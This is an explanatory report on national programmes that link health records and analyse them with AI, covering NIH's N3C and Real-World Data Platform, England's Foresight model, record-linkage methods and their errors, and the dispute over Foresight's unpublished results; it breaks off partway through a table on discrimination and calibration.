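# National programmes that analyse linked health records with AI: design, privacy and public reception

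## What national health-data analysis programmes are

National health-data analysis programmes are government-backed schemes that combine health records on a large part of a population so that analysts can study them together. Hospitals, family doctors, insurers and pharmacies created most of these records to treat patients or to get paid. The programmes put them to secondary use, which means any use other than treating the patient whom the record describes. Medical research is the best-known secondary use, and others include planning and policy. Much of the newer work relies on machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer.

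Officials may use linked health records to find out how many children have autism, which older people will need a hospital bed next winter, or whether a medicine causes harm. How much anyone should trust the answer depends first on what the records contain, and then on the kind of question.

### The records and their gaps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, calls this material real-world data. In its guidance *Real-World Data* (2024), the agency notes that insurers' and hospitals' databases record patients only when they have contact with the health system. The data therefore can't distinguish a person with diabetes who never sees a doctor from a person without diabetes.

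Claims data are bills sent to insurers. Private insurers hold the claims of their own members. In the United States, the main public collection is held by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for Medicare and Medicaid. Medicare mainly insures people over 65, and Medicaid covers people on low incomes. Claims show diagnoses, procedures, dates and who provided the care. Their strength is coverage. The Research Data Assistance Center (ResDAC), which supports researchers who use CMS data, estimates in *Strengths and Limitations of CMS Administrative Data in Research* (2021) that Medicare enrols over 98 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over. Medicare claims also record a patient's care across different providers. However, they contain little clinical detail. A claim can show lung cancer but not its stage, and it never includes blood pressure or the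 results of common tests. As a rule of thumb, ResDAC suggests that information in a claim will be of better quality if it affects payment.

An electronic health record (EHR) is the clinical record a provider keeps, with diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and notes. It is much more detailed than an insurance claim but less complete. Its contents depend on each clinic's habits, and it may omit care the patient received elsewhere. According to the FDA, a missing laboratory result can mean that the doctor never ordered the test, the patient never had it, nobody stored the result, or the result was lost when the data were converted for research. Doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, so patients with a result on file differ from those without one.

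Pharmacies and insurers hold records of dispensed medicines. Medicare's drug data list the medicine, dose, quantity and days supplied, according to UCSF Pepper Center's *Medicare Data*, but most drugs given during a hospital stay fall under a single bundled payment and are not recorded separately. The files also carry no diagnosis codes, so an analyst has to guess why a patient received a drug that has several uses. Outside hospitals and infusion clinics, the data show prescribing and dispensing, but generally not whether the patient took the drug. Medicines bought without a prescription are mostly missing from every source described so far.

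Unlike most health records, registry data are collected for study. A registry is a maintained list of people who share a condition or exposure, and public agencies, hospitals, charities and drug companies all run them. The organisers decide in advance what to ask. According to FDA's *Real-World Data* (2023), a companion guidance, registries can therefore include information that claims and EHRs may lack, such as disease severity, whether patients keep to their treatment, and patients' own reports of how they feel. But a registry for one disease may hold little about a patient's other illnesses, and the people who join and stay may be sicker or better supported than those who don't.

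Wearable devices such as smartwatches add data on heart rate, sleep and movement between appointments. The device makers usually hold these data. They cover only people who buy a device and keep wearing it, and they don't include diagnoses.

The main reason to link different kinds of health records is that each contains some information the others lack. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is piloting a link between cancer registries and hospital records to follow patients throughout their care. *NIH Real World Data Network* (Kleinstreuer, 2025) lists a far wider set of sources for a national system: pharmacy chains, health organisations, claims, clinical and environmental data, sensors and wearables. Some gaps will remain even after linking, because the information was never recorded.

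### Three kinds of question

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides the scientific uses of data into description, prediction and causal inference. The same database can be excellent for one of these uses and nearly useless for another.

A descriptive question is about how common a condition is, who has it and where. In *Autism Spectrum Disorder Incidence by Age and Sex*, Messias, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked how newly recorded autism diagnoses changed between 2016 and 2024 in one large US health system. Such work can help policymakers plan services, according to *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* (2025). The method is essentially counting, but a rise in recorded diagnoses could come from more autism, more assessments, or both.

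A predictive question is about what will happen. In Scotland, a score named SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates each person's chance of needing urgent hospital care within the next year. Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland* reports that SPARRA covers about 80 per cent of residents and produces new scores every month. The inputs include hospital visits, prescriptions and long-term conditions, according to Thoma's slides on the model. Anyone with the data can test the scores without knowing why the inputs predict admission. If the scores are accurate, about 30 in every 100 people who scored 30 per cent will have needed urgent hospital care by the end of the year.

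A causal question asks what would have happened if something had been different. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, an algorithm can learn to predict infant deaths from a large database of pregnancies, perhaps very well. Whether smoking in pregnancy causes infant deaths is harder to establish, because women who smoke also differ from women who don't in drinking, diet and access to prenatal care, which affect the baby too. This problem is called confounding, where a third factor produces a misleading association between the supposed cause and the outcome. Researchers have to use knowledge from outside the data to decide which differences to allow for. Nobody can observe the same pregnancy both with and without smoking, so researchers can't check a causal answer against later outcomes as they can a prediction.

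Official announcements tend not to distinguish the three. In *NIH, CMS Partner to Advance Understanding of Autism* (2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a data partnership between NIH and CMS and promised research on the "root causes" of autism. It listed four topics for researchers. Three are largely descriptive: diagnosis trends, access to care, and the economic burden on families and health systems. The other, how patients fare after particular treatments, is causal but has little to do with what causes autism.

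### What machine learning adds

A machine-learning system learns to make predictions from a large set of past cases with known outcomes. To predict hospital admissions, for example, developers give an algorithm the histories of several million patients, including whether each was admitted. The algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit those outcomes. The developers then measure how accurately it predicts admissions for patients whose outcomes they held back. Other methods look for groups of similar patients and do not need known outcomes.

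One use of AI on health records is to extract information from doctors' notes. A doctor may type that a patient stopped a drug because of muscle pain, a fact that no coded field will hold. Language software can find such facts in the notes of millions of patients, more than any team of people could practically read. The FDA cautions that all such methods still need considerable human curation and decision-making, which introduces further variability.

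Another job is classification, deciding which patients have a condition. Researchers have long done this with a computable phenotype, a coded rule such as "two diabetes diagnoses and one prescription for a diabetes drug". Machine learning can derive a subtler rule from cases that doctors have reviewed. With either method, even a low error rate can produce many false cases when few people have the condition. In a population of one million where 10,000 people have the condition, a rule that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else yields 9,000 true cases and 9,900 false ones, so more than half of the people in the resulting study don't have the condition.

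Forecasting draws more attention than any other use of these programmes. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool* (2024) describes the fourth version of SPARRA, which was built by applying machine learning to the records of about 4.8 million Scottish residents, and reports better predictions than Scotland's earlier scores gave. Newer generative models use the method behind chatbots, treating a medical history as a sequence and predicting the next event as a chatbot predicts the next word.

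Finally, a computer can search for associations on a scale that no person would attempt, such as between every drug and every later diagnosis. If researchers test 1,000 pairs with no real connection at the conventional 5 per cent threshold, about 50 will appear connected by chance, and confounding adds further false leads. The search therefore produces candidates for study. Machine learning can also help with the study itself, but *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* (2022) explains that researchers must first arrange the data so that the assumptions behind a causal claim hold.

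### Treatment, operations and secondary use

In a secondary-use programme, analysts study many people at once, usually through de-identified data, from which names and other direct identifiers have been removed or replaced. A clear example is the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C), an NIH collection of hospital records. *N3C Community Forum* (2026), a presentation by NCATS, the NIH centre in charge, describes it as "secondary use only with no participant contact". People often confuse secondary-use programmes with treatment systems and operational systems. A treatment system shows clinicians the identifiable records of patients in their care. Examples include a hospital's EHR and a health information exchange, a US state or regional system through which providers share identifiable records for care. An operational system helps managers run a service by tracking things like beds,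 waiting lists and staff rotas.

These categories overlap more than their names suggest. Planning next year's services, for example, counts as secondary use, but managers do it with operational data. SPARRA falls into all of the categories. A doctor can look at one patient's score and arrange extra support before a crisis. Health officials can add up the scores across a district to estimate demand and share out resources. Researchers used the underlying records to build the new version and to study which groups have emergency admissions and why. Most patients would expect their doctor to see the score, but far fewer will have thought about the research.

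### The main programmes

In the United States, NIH is building the Real-World Data Platform to link records from many sources for research on autism and chronic disease. N3C, which will form part of the platform, began as a response to COVID-19 and gathers EHR data from more than 75 institutions. NCI's *NIH seeks input on technologies for high quality provenanced health data* describes how NIH asked suppliers about their technology, prices and experience for Data COUNTS, the platform's data-collection arm. Unlike in these programmes, the participants in All of Us volunteered. There are more than 747,000 of them, with over 535,000 whole genomes linked to nearly 482,000 health records (NIH, 2026). FDA's Sentinel system monitors the safety of medicines already on sale by sending each question to its members' separate databases and collecting the results.

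In England, the NHS England Secure Data Environment gives approved researchers controlled access to de-identified data on 57 million people. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) describes Foresight, a generative model that a team from King's College London and University College London set out to train inside this environment. The government has also announced a Health Data Research Service to make such access easier. The NHS Federated Data Platform, by contrast, is software mainly for running services.

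The European Health Data Space is a European Union law that sets common rules for using health records across member states. Canada has put more than $100 million into VITAL, a platform on which provinces share AI models while keeping patient records within their own borders.

### The case for them, and three worries

Pooling records gives researchers more cases of rare conditions to study. If a condition affects one person in 100,000, a hospital group with half a million patients can expect to have five cases, which support almost no conclusion, while England as a whole can expect about 570. NCATS makes the same point about complex diseases and health disparities. It also says that a study takes about one month in N3C, compared with twelve or more through traditional data partnerships. NCATS was asking institutions to contribute data when it gave those figures, and it cited no studies to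 support them. It is still plausible that N3C is faster, since a researcher who negotiates with each hospital separately can lose a year to contracts. National coverage also brings in minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out.

A larger dataset reduces random error but doesn't fill gaps in the records, so 57 million histories that omit over-the-counter painkillers still can't show what those drugs do. An accurate prediction also doesn't show which action would improve the outcome. Hernán and colleagues observe that a previous hospital stay may help to predict which heart-failure patients will die, but that nobody would suggest keeping such patients out of hospital to save them. It is easy to mistake a predictor for a cause when the factor is less obvious, and a government that does so may warn people off a safe medicine or pay for a useless programme.

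Another worry is that people could be identified from their health records even after their names are removed, exposing things they have told only their doctor. Dean Regier and Bret Nestor, health researchers at the University of British Columbia, argue in Canada Healthwatch's *Health data sharing across provinces* (2026) that each leak of other personal data makes it easier to match records to people, so a dataset that was safe five years ago may no longer be. They extend this concern to platforms like VITAL, because a trained model can reveal some of its training records.

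The last worry is that someone may use the information patients provide to get treatment for a purpose they never had in mind and might have refused. This worry would remain even if every answer were right and no record ever leaked. In June 2026, Seitz and Tahir reported in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records* that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted to work with the state organisations that help health systems share records, and to search millions of those records for clues about autism and vaccines.

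## Linking records from separate sources

The United States has no central health service and so no central store of health records. Each hospital, clinic, pharmacy and insurer holds its own piece of a patient's history, and no common patient number connects them. NIH's Real-World Data Platform is meant to connect these records for research. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the idea to advisers in April 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS and NIH launch autism research project using Medicare and Medicaid data*, HHS then said the platform would "link existing datasets" and not be an autism registry.

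NIH is building on N3C, which it launched in 2020 as the National COVID Cohort Collaborative. NCATS now calls N3C and Data COUNTS "the bones" of the platform. Sidky (2025), then N3C's technical lead, reports in *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative* that 96 institutions signed the original agreement to send data. Twelve institutions later tested the system on Alzheimer's, lung and kidney disease, and 18 joined a second pilot that includes cancer.

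Most of the process described below is still a design. Researchers can use N3C's COVID-era data today, but in April 2026 NCATS was not accepting new records.

### A record's route through the platform

Consider an imaginary boy, Daniel Lopez, who is seven and insured by Medicaid. One hospital diagnosed his autism and another treats his epilepsy.

Each hospital first identifies which patients to include. The rule in NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Community Forum* (2026) covers patients of any age with at least two visits, at least 30 days apart, and clinically relevant data. NCATS argues that because the rule excludes no demographic group, the data will accurately reflect each hospital's patients. This seems overstated, because the rule excludes people who visit only once, and they are probably healthier than the rest or less able to get care. If each hospital applies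 the rule to its own records alone, it also excludes a child who visits two hospitals once each. Linkage can't recover the child's records, because neither hospital will have sent them.

In the next step, ingestion, the hospital sends its file to a storage and processing area run by a contractor, Axle Informatics. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lists 18 kinds of identifier, and by Sidky's count the file omits 16 of them. Daniel's name and street address stay at the hospital, but the file, known as a limited data set, can include his ZIP code and the dates of his care.

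Hospitals store records in different formats, so the platform converts them all to a common data model, a standard layout with standard codes. N3C uses a model called OMOP, which has separate tables for people, visits, diagnoses, drugs and measurements, and takes the code for each entry from a shared vocabulary. If one hospital files a patient's epilepsy under a billing code and another uses its own label, both become the same OMOP concept. Conversion also makes a blood glucose of 126 milligrams per decilitre from one laboratory comparable with 7.0 millimoles per litre from another. An analyst can then run the same program on every hospital's data. Sidky describes a hypothetical sepsis study run by six institutions without N3C. The partners reach this stage only in month ten, and each has to clean and convert its own data.

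Conversion can lose detail, because when a hospital draws a distinction that the shared vocabulary lacks, someone has to choose the nearest code. The meaning of a code can also change over the years. OHDSI, the research network that maintains OMOP, is working on both problems. Its *Weekly Community Call Meetings* lists projects on using language models to classify code mappings and on detecting changes in meaning.

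Quality checks appear at several points in the diagram that Kleinstreuer showed NIH's advisers in September 2025. They can catch a death dated before a birth, a weight in pounds entered as kilograms, or a hospital whose laboratory results stop for a month. They can't fill gaps, and one adviser asked about the high rate of missing data in N3C. Susan Gregurick, who runs NIH's data science office, replied that the missing data were the reason for Data COUNTS, according to NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting September 11–12, 2025 Meeting Minutes* (2026). Data COUNTS places people inside health institutions to improve records at their source, and tracks where each item came from. NIH's request to suppliers stayed open until 22 September 2026, according to the National Cancer Institute (2026).

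The platform de-identifies the data further. One version omits 17 of the 18 identifiers, and another consists of synthetic, computer-generated records. Studies that need exact dates or places can still use the fuller limited data set, although those details make it easier to identify the person a record describes. The hospital also computes tokens, which are coded strings derived from details such as name and date of birth, so that records can be matched without names.

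N3C's July 2026 design links hospital records to CMS claims, death records and geographical data. The Regenstrief Institute, a research organisation in Indiana, does the linkage. Kleinstreuer's list also includes disease registries, health information exchanges and commercial data.

Geographical links add facts about a place to a person's record. Daniel's ZIP code can link his record to local pollution levels or show how rural the area is. But the pollution levels are averages for his neighbourhood, and if his family has moved, it may be the wrong neighbourhood for a study of his mother's pregnancy. Kleinstreuer's plan includes residential histories, which would help with families who have moved.

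Two hospitals sent records for Daniel, so he at first appears in the data as two boys, one with autism and one with epilepsy. The platform is meant to remove such duplicates with a master index that has one entry per person. Without this step, patient counts would be too high, and a study of epilepsy in autistic children would miss him.

Language software then adds facts from doctors' notes, a step that Kleinstreuer's diagram labels "NLP & AI Enrichment". If a note reads "no seizures since March, brother has epilepsy", the software could mistakenly record a recent seizure or list the brother's epilepsy as the patient's. Kleinstreuer's slides give no error rate for this step. Notes tend to contain names, so a hospital has to remove them first or run the software on its own computers.

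Finally, a researcher would request patients who fit a computable phenotype, a rule that combines criteria such as age, diagnoses, test results and drugs. For each approved project, the platform would assemble a workspace containing only the matching patients' records. In the earlier pilots, NCATS had to build a separate environment for each disease. Researchers could also reuse each other's rules, which would make studies easier to compare but could spread a faulty rule from one study to the next.

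### Exact and probabilistic linkage

The simplest way to link two records is to require that an identifier match exactly. This works well when both records contain the same reliable number, such as a Medicaid number. Without one, the software must use names, dates of birth and addresses, and exact matching misses anyone whose surname has a typing error in one file.

Probabilistic linkage weighs the evidence instead. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau, set out the standard theory in 1969. For each field, such as surname, the method needs two probabilities:

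- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, change their names and make typing errors.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It is about one half for sex and tiny for date of birth.

When a field agrees, it adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. When it disagrees, it adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

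Suppose a hospital record for Daniel and a Medicaid record agree on everything except ZIP code. Plausible values for *m* and *u* give the following score.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname (Lopez) | 0.95 | 0.003 | Agrees | +8.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.00004 | Agrees | +14.6 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | Agrees | +1.0 |
| ZIP code | 0.80 | 0.001 | Disagrees | −2.3 |
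| Total | | | | +21.6 |

A score of 21.6 means that this pattern is about three million times as likely if the records belong to the same boy as if they don't. The chance that the link is right also depends on how many other people he could be confused with. If the Medicaid file covers a million people and Daniel is one of them, the odds that any given record is his are one in a million before any comparison. Multiplying those odds by three million gives about three to one, or a 75 per cent chance that the link is right. If the ZIP codes had agreed, the score would have been 33.5 and the odds about 12,000 to one.

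Adding up the weights assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently of each other, which isn't always true. A twin brother at the same address would also score 33.5. Comparing first names would usually distinguish the twins, which is one reason real systems compare more fields than this example does.

The programme then has to choose a threshold score above which two records are treated as belonging to the same person. Lowering the threshold finds more true matches but also links more records from different people. Many programmes set two thresholds and have a person review the pairs that score between them.

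### Matching people without exchanging names

Hospitals and insurers are reluctant to share lists of names, and the law often restricts it. Privacy-preserving record linkage lets them match people's records without sharing names. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a fixed-length string and is impractical to reverse.

The two bodies first agree on a secret key, which details to use and how to standardise them. Daniel's hospital standardises his name and date of birth, adds the key and runs the hash function, which might return "7f3a9c" (real tokens are much longer). CMS does the same with his Medicaid record. Because the inputs are identical, the tokens are too. Each body sends its tokens to Regenstrief, the "honest broker", each with a record number that means nothing outside the project. Regenstrief matches the tokens and reports which record numbers belong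 together. The hospital and CMS never see each other's lists, and Regenstrief doesn't need names or diagnoses.

A hash function gives completely different results for "Lopez" and "Lopes", so one wrong letter breaks the match. Programmes partly solve this by making several tokens from different combinations of details, for example one that uses only the first initial or the sound of the surname. Looser tokens match more records despite errors, but they also wrongly link more records from different people, such as twins named Daniel and David. Nobody can check a doubtful match against the names, because the broker doesn't have them.

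Protecting people's identities also depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who obtained it could run a list of names and birth dates, such as a voter roll, through the same calculation and see which token each person's details produce.

### How linkage errors distort results

Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 people take a drug that doubles the risk of an illness from 1 to 2 per cent. Of these users, 400 fall ill, as do 800 of the 80,000 others, so perfectly linked records give a risk ratio of 2.0.

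Now suppose that the drug information comes from a separate file, and that 10 per cent of its records are linked to random people. Of the 20,000 apparent users, 18,000 are correct. The other 2,000 are random people, a fifth of whom take the drug anyway, so 1,600 non-users are counted as users. Likewise, 1,600 real users are counted as non-users. The apparent users now have 384 cases (1.92 per cent) and the apparent non-users have 816 (1.02 per cent), so the measured risk ratio is about 1.88. If 30 per cent of the records were linked to random people, it would be 1.66.

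Random errors like these make the groups more alike and pull the ratio towards 1, so they may hide a real harm but are unlikely to create the appearance of harm where there is none.

Linkage errors concentrated in one group can make a drug with no effect appear to have one. For example, half of a population of 100,000 might have a 3 per cent risk of an illness and the other half a 1 per cent risk, with a fifth of each half using the drug. Linkage works perfectly for the low-risk half but loses the drug records of 30 per cent of users in the high-risk half. Researchers therefore count those 3,000 people as non-users, and find 310 cases among 17,000 apparent users (1.82 per cent) and 1,690 among 83,000 apparent non-users (2.04 per cent). The ratio is 0.90, so the drug appears to cut the risk by a tenth. More data with the same pattern of errors would make researchers more confident in this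 wrong result.

An analyst who knew which half each person belonged to could compare users and non-users within each half and would correctly find no effect, but analysts often don't know this. Links tend to fail for people who move a lot, change their surnames, or have names that clerks spell in several ways. Newborns are particularly hard to link because their first record may read only "Baby Boy Lopez", which is a problem for any study that follows children from birth.

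Linkage errors do more harm when whether records link depends on the illness. A child with an autism diagnosis probably sees more doctors, which gives clerks more chances to correct a misspelt name. Suppose a fifth of children had a harmless exposure, and linkage finds the record of it for 95 per cent of exposed children with a diagnosis but only 85 per cent of those without. The exposure will appear to raise the risk of autism by about 14 per cent. Comparing children within groups doesn't remove this error. Researchers can look for it by checking how people whose records linked differ from those whose records didn't.

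At the September 2025 meeting, adviser Russell Van Gelder warned that false discoveries were likely in such a large dataset. Kleinstreuer replied that a closed workspace would support reproducible analyses that others could verify, according to NIH. Such checks would not catch every false discovery, because a second team that used the same faulty links would reproduce the same false result.

### The shutdown of 2025

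N3C, the system at the centre of the partnership with CMS, went offline on 27 September 2025. This was less than five months after HHS announced the partnership and fifteen days after Kleinstreuer had described N3C to the advisers as a foundation of the new network. Bhattacharya had hoped to pilot the new platform within six months of its launch. NCATS later called the shutdown "sudden and unexpected". It attributed the shutdown to an HHS order to consolidate computer platforms and said that N3C's performance was not the reason.

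Four days later, much of the federal government closed until 12 November because of a budget dispute. NCATS staff worked through the closure and backed up 80 terabytes of harmonised records, more than 100,000 pieces of code and all but 12 of 1,034 research projects. The platform reopened briefly in December, and the rebuilding began on 12 January 2026. Researchers regained access on 2 March, according to Case Western Reserve University's *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened* (2026).

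In January, NCATS listed what was missing from the new N3C platform, including the contents of research projects, the tools in which many users had written their code, and more than 190 past releases of the data. Only two releases of each version remained. Scientists who had published results from a missing release could no longer rerun their analyses there on exactly the same data, though NCATS published an archive of the code that had processed the records. N3C had also stopped receiving COVID data from hospitals, so its collection of records no longer grows.

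In the old N3C, engineers cleaned raw files and researchers analysed them on a single data platform, Foundry, made by the US company Palantir. The new design, now being built, runs ingestion, phenotype building, access management and analysis as separate applications. NCATS wants to be able to replace any supplier, so that one failure can't take down the whole system again.

Contributors had also raised concerns about storing raw data where the analysis takes place. In April 2026, NCATS promised to keep raw data out of Foundry. Raw files are to stay in Axle's area, where automated software does the routine processing. However, the cleaned data that go into Foundry will still describe individual patients, and the limited version can include dates and ZIP codes.

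### What is running and what is planned

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| COVID-era hospital records | Open to researchers since March, with no new submissions |
| New hospital records for all conditions | No ingestion in April; planned for autumn and winter |
| Separate area for raw data | Prototypes on synthetic data in April; separation still planned in July |
| Workspaces built for each project | Planned for winter 2026 and 2027 |
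| CMS data on autism | Agreement with CMS announced in May 2025; part of N3C's planned linkage |
| Data COUNTS | NIH still seeking suggestions for technology in September |
| Pharmacy chains, wearables, link to FDA's Sentinel | Part of the 2025 vision |

In July, NCATS listed five signed data transfer agreements under the phase planned for autumn and winter. The original COVID database had 96. Hospitals were willing to share records on that scale in a pandemic, but they have not yet shown that they will do so for research on all diseases. At the most recent forum, on 30 October, NCATS discussed ORBIT (its system for enrolling users and managing their access) and a research competition that will use N3C data.

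NIH's Autism Data Science Initiative, which is separate from the platform, gives grants to independent teams to combine and analyse data themselves. The teams may add their data to the platform but don't have to, so their findings are not evidence that the platform works.

The platform's future funding is unclear. N3C received an extra $4 million in 2026. For 2027, the administration proposed $60 million for research on chronic disease, which Bhattacharya told Senate appropriators would draw on real-world data. NCATS listed the $60 million among HHS budget priorities at its April forum but did not give N3C's share, so the whole sum should not be treated as the platform's budget.

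The administration also asked Congress to cut NCATS's total budget. NCATS's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026) requests $873.3 million, $69.0 million (7.3 per cent) less than in 2026, but still plans to broaden N3C. The NCATS Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, wanted $70 million more for N3C alone. A House committee's bill would instead raise NCATS's total by $12 million, to $954.32 million, according to the Clinical Research Forum. The Senate had not yet begun work on its version.

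## AI models trained on a whole population's records

England already has linked records on almost its whole population in one secure environment, which NIH is still building. In December 2023, the Foresight team gained approval to train its model on England's records. The team wanted a single model that could estimate the chance of almost any medical event for anyone in England, whereas Scotland's SPARRA predicts only urgent hospital care. NHS England paused the project in June 2025, before any results had left the secure environment.

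### From a medical history to a forecast

Ellershaw (2025), one of Foresight's developers, writes in a set of slides that "Foresight is to EHR [electronic health records], as GPT is to text". GPT models, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a medical history, a token is a fact or an event.

Take an imaginary patient, Joan Price, who has diabetes and a weak heart. Software would turn her record into a sequence like this:

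female → 2021 → age 74 → type 2 diabetes → metformin → 2022 → age 75 → heart failure → furosemide

Foresight's sequences combine fixed characteristics, calendar time, age and coded medical events. Calendar time matters because a cough in April 2020 meant something different from a cough in April 2019. The model's vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens includes standard codes for diagnoses and operations. If something in a patient's life has no token, the model can't use it or predict it.

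During training, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose that after Joan's heart failure diagnosis it gives 20 per cent to furosemide, a drug that clears excess fluid. Furosemide is the next entry in her record, so the penalty is −ln(0.20), or 1.61. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. If the probability rises to 25 per cent, the penalty falls to 1.39. The algorithm repeats this over billions of events, and nobody has to label them, because the records already show what came next.

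Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives the probability of a whole history:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To forecast Joan's next year, the computer starts from her history and draws the next token at random, according to the model's probabilities. It adds that token to the history and draws again, until a simulated year has passed. She might have two clinic appointments and a new prescription in one run, and an emergency admission for pneumonia in another. If 280 of 1,000 runs include an emergency admission, her estimated risk is 28 per cent. The method's main attraction is that the same runs can be used to estimate her risk of a stroke, kidney disease or death.

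More runs make the estimate more precise. With 1,000 runs, repeating the exercise would usually give Joan a risk between 25 and 31 per cent. With 25 runs, it could easily give anything from 10 to 46 per cent, and a complication with a risk of one in 1,000 would usually not appear at all. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a similar family of models from the US records company Epic. To compare simulated events with real ones, the team did 25 one-year runs for each of 20,000 patients, which is plenty for checking averages but too few to advise one patient. More runs don't help if the model's probabilities are wrong, and an early mistake can lead to others, because each simulated event becomes part of the history the computer uses to draw the next.

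### Foresight's three versions

The first Foresight model was trained mainly on doctors' notes. In *Foresight* (2022), researchers used software to find diseases, symptoms, drugs and procedures in hospital records, put them in time order and trained a model to predict the next one. *Clinical Insights* (2024), a review of medical language models, describes the model as based on GPT-2 and covering over 800,000 patients from three hospitals. Ellershaw's slides list 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital in London.

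Five clinicians reviewed this version's forecasts for 34 invented patients and judged 97 per cent of its top suggested disorders relevant. This shows that the suggestions were medically plausible, but their accuracy couldn't be checked because invented patients have no later records. A forecast of the most probable next disorder may also be of little use to doctors, who already know, for example, that a patient with diabetes may develop high blood pressure, and a less likely emergency may matter far more.

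The first version of Foresight started with no medical knowledge, so the developers built Foresight 2 from two existing language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. *Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting* (2024) describes how they trained these models further on hospital data from MIMIC-III, a public research dataset. The developers also kept some of the text around each event, which can show how severe a condition was.

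The England version uses the Llama architecture (the layout of its calculations), but the team trained it from random starting values, so it contains nothing that Llama 2 had learned from text. It has 243 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is about a thirtieth as many as Llama 2 7B. The team trained it in four days on eight graphics processors. This was a small training run by 2025 standards, but permission to use such data was rare.

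NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered 57 million people and over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Ellershaw's slides give about 8 billion events, while *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the national institute that helped arrange access, lists 29 datasets in its register entry, *CCU078*, including GP records, hospital visits, dispensed medicines, vaccinations and deaths. Ellershaw counts eight datasets, perhaps because the team trained the model on only some of the 29.

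Richard Dobson, who co-leads the project, called the data "broad but shallow" in the announcement by King's College London. The data lack doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. By the review's count, the England version learned from about 70 times as many people as the London one, but it had less information about each of them, so good results in London don't show that the England version works.

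The team meant to predict events such as heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses. Ellershaw's test plan covers about 1,500 diseases, with forecasts for the 30 days after a COVID infection and for the whole of 2023. According to the register entry, the model could be used to identify people at high risk early, or to simulate clinical trials that predict the effect of changing a medicine. The second use would require estimating cause and effect, which takes more than accurate prediction.

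Planners would add up individual risks, as Scottish officials can with SPARRA scores. If 10,000 older residents of a district have an average 12 per cent risk of emergency admission, the hospital should expect about 1,200 admissions. The simulated histories could also show which illnesses would cause these admissions and in which months they would occur.

Local hospitals and national policymakers already use an NHS simulation model of hospital demand. According to the Strategy Unit's *Building a model by the NHS, for the NHS* (2025), it draws on 500 million anonymised records and produces hundreds of possible futures and an average forecast. Anyone can inspect its code. Foresight would offer more detail about individual patients, but Foresight and its predictions have to stay inside the secure environment, where few planners could examine them.

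### The 2026 preprint and the missing results

In August 2026, Foresight's researchers released a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of NHS records and is openly hostile to the project, quotes the preprint's central passage in *The Adolescent Health Study*. In it, the researchers say that they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training data, had predicted COVID-related outcomes for test patients, and had calculated overall measures of performance.

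However, the researchers write that these results "had not yet been requested for export" when NHS England paused their access. NHS England told Digital Health News that an NHS employee has to check every result before it leaves the environment (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The preprint therefore describes the model and how the team tested it, but doesn't give the accuracy figures. Without them, nobody outside the environment can tell whether Foresight predicts better than SPARRA or a much simpler model.

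The researchers and two government ministers presented Foresight to the public in May 2025. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks what evidence supported the claims of success if no checked results existed. It argues that the researchers must produce checked results, or admit either that the announcement had no basis or that they broke the data-handling rules.

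The dates support part of this charge. King's College London published its announcement on 7 May, about four weeks before the pause, so the team had not yet asked to export any results. But most of the announcement was about the future, describing a model that "is being trained" and what it "could" do. medConfidential also leaves out a fourth explanation, that the researchers based their hopes on the London version, which Dobson cited in the announcement. The London work was a fair reason to try a national model, though not evidence that the national model worked.

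The charge is stronger against some of the other statements. King's College London also said that "all predictions are rigorously tested for accuracy against real-world outcomes". The headline of *Foresight AI*, the Science Media Centre's page for a press briefing, says the model "predicts healthcare needs". NHS England's case study says Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", although it also says the model is still in development. A reader could reasonably take these statements to mean that somebody had seen good results.

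The preprint's explanation is that the project was paused before the team had asked to export anything. HDR UK's AI strategy still lists the work as an existing activity, while NHS England's page describes it as paused. The pause followed a dispute over whether permission to use GP data for COVID research covered the project. The accuracy question would be much easier to settle, since a page of summary statistics would be enough and need not include any patient's record.

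### Discrimination and calibration

Those statistics would have to cover two separate qualities, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to people who go on to have an event than to people who don't. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the event happens. The table shows two models' predictions for the same five patients.

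| Patient | Model A | Model B | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | No |
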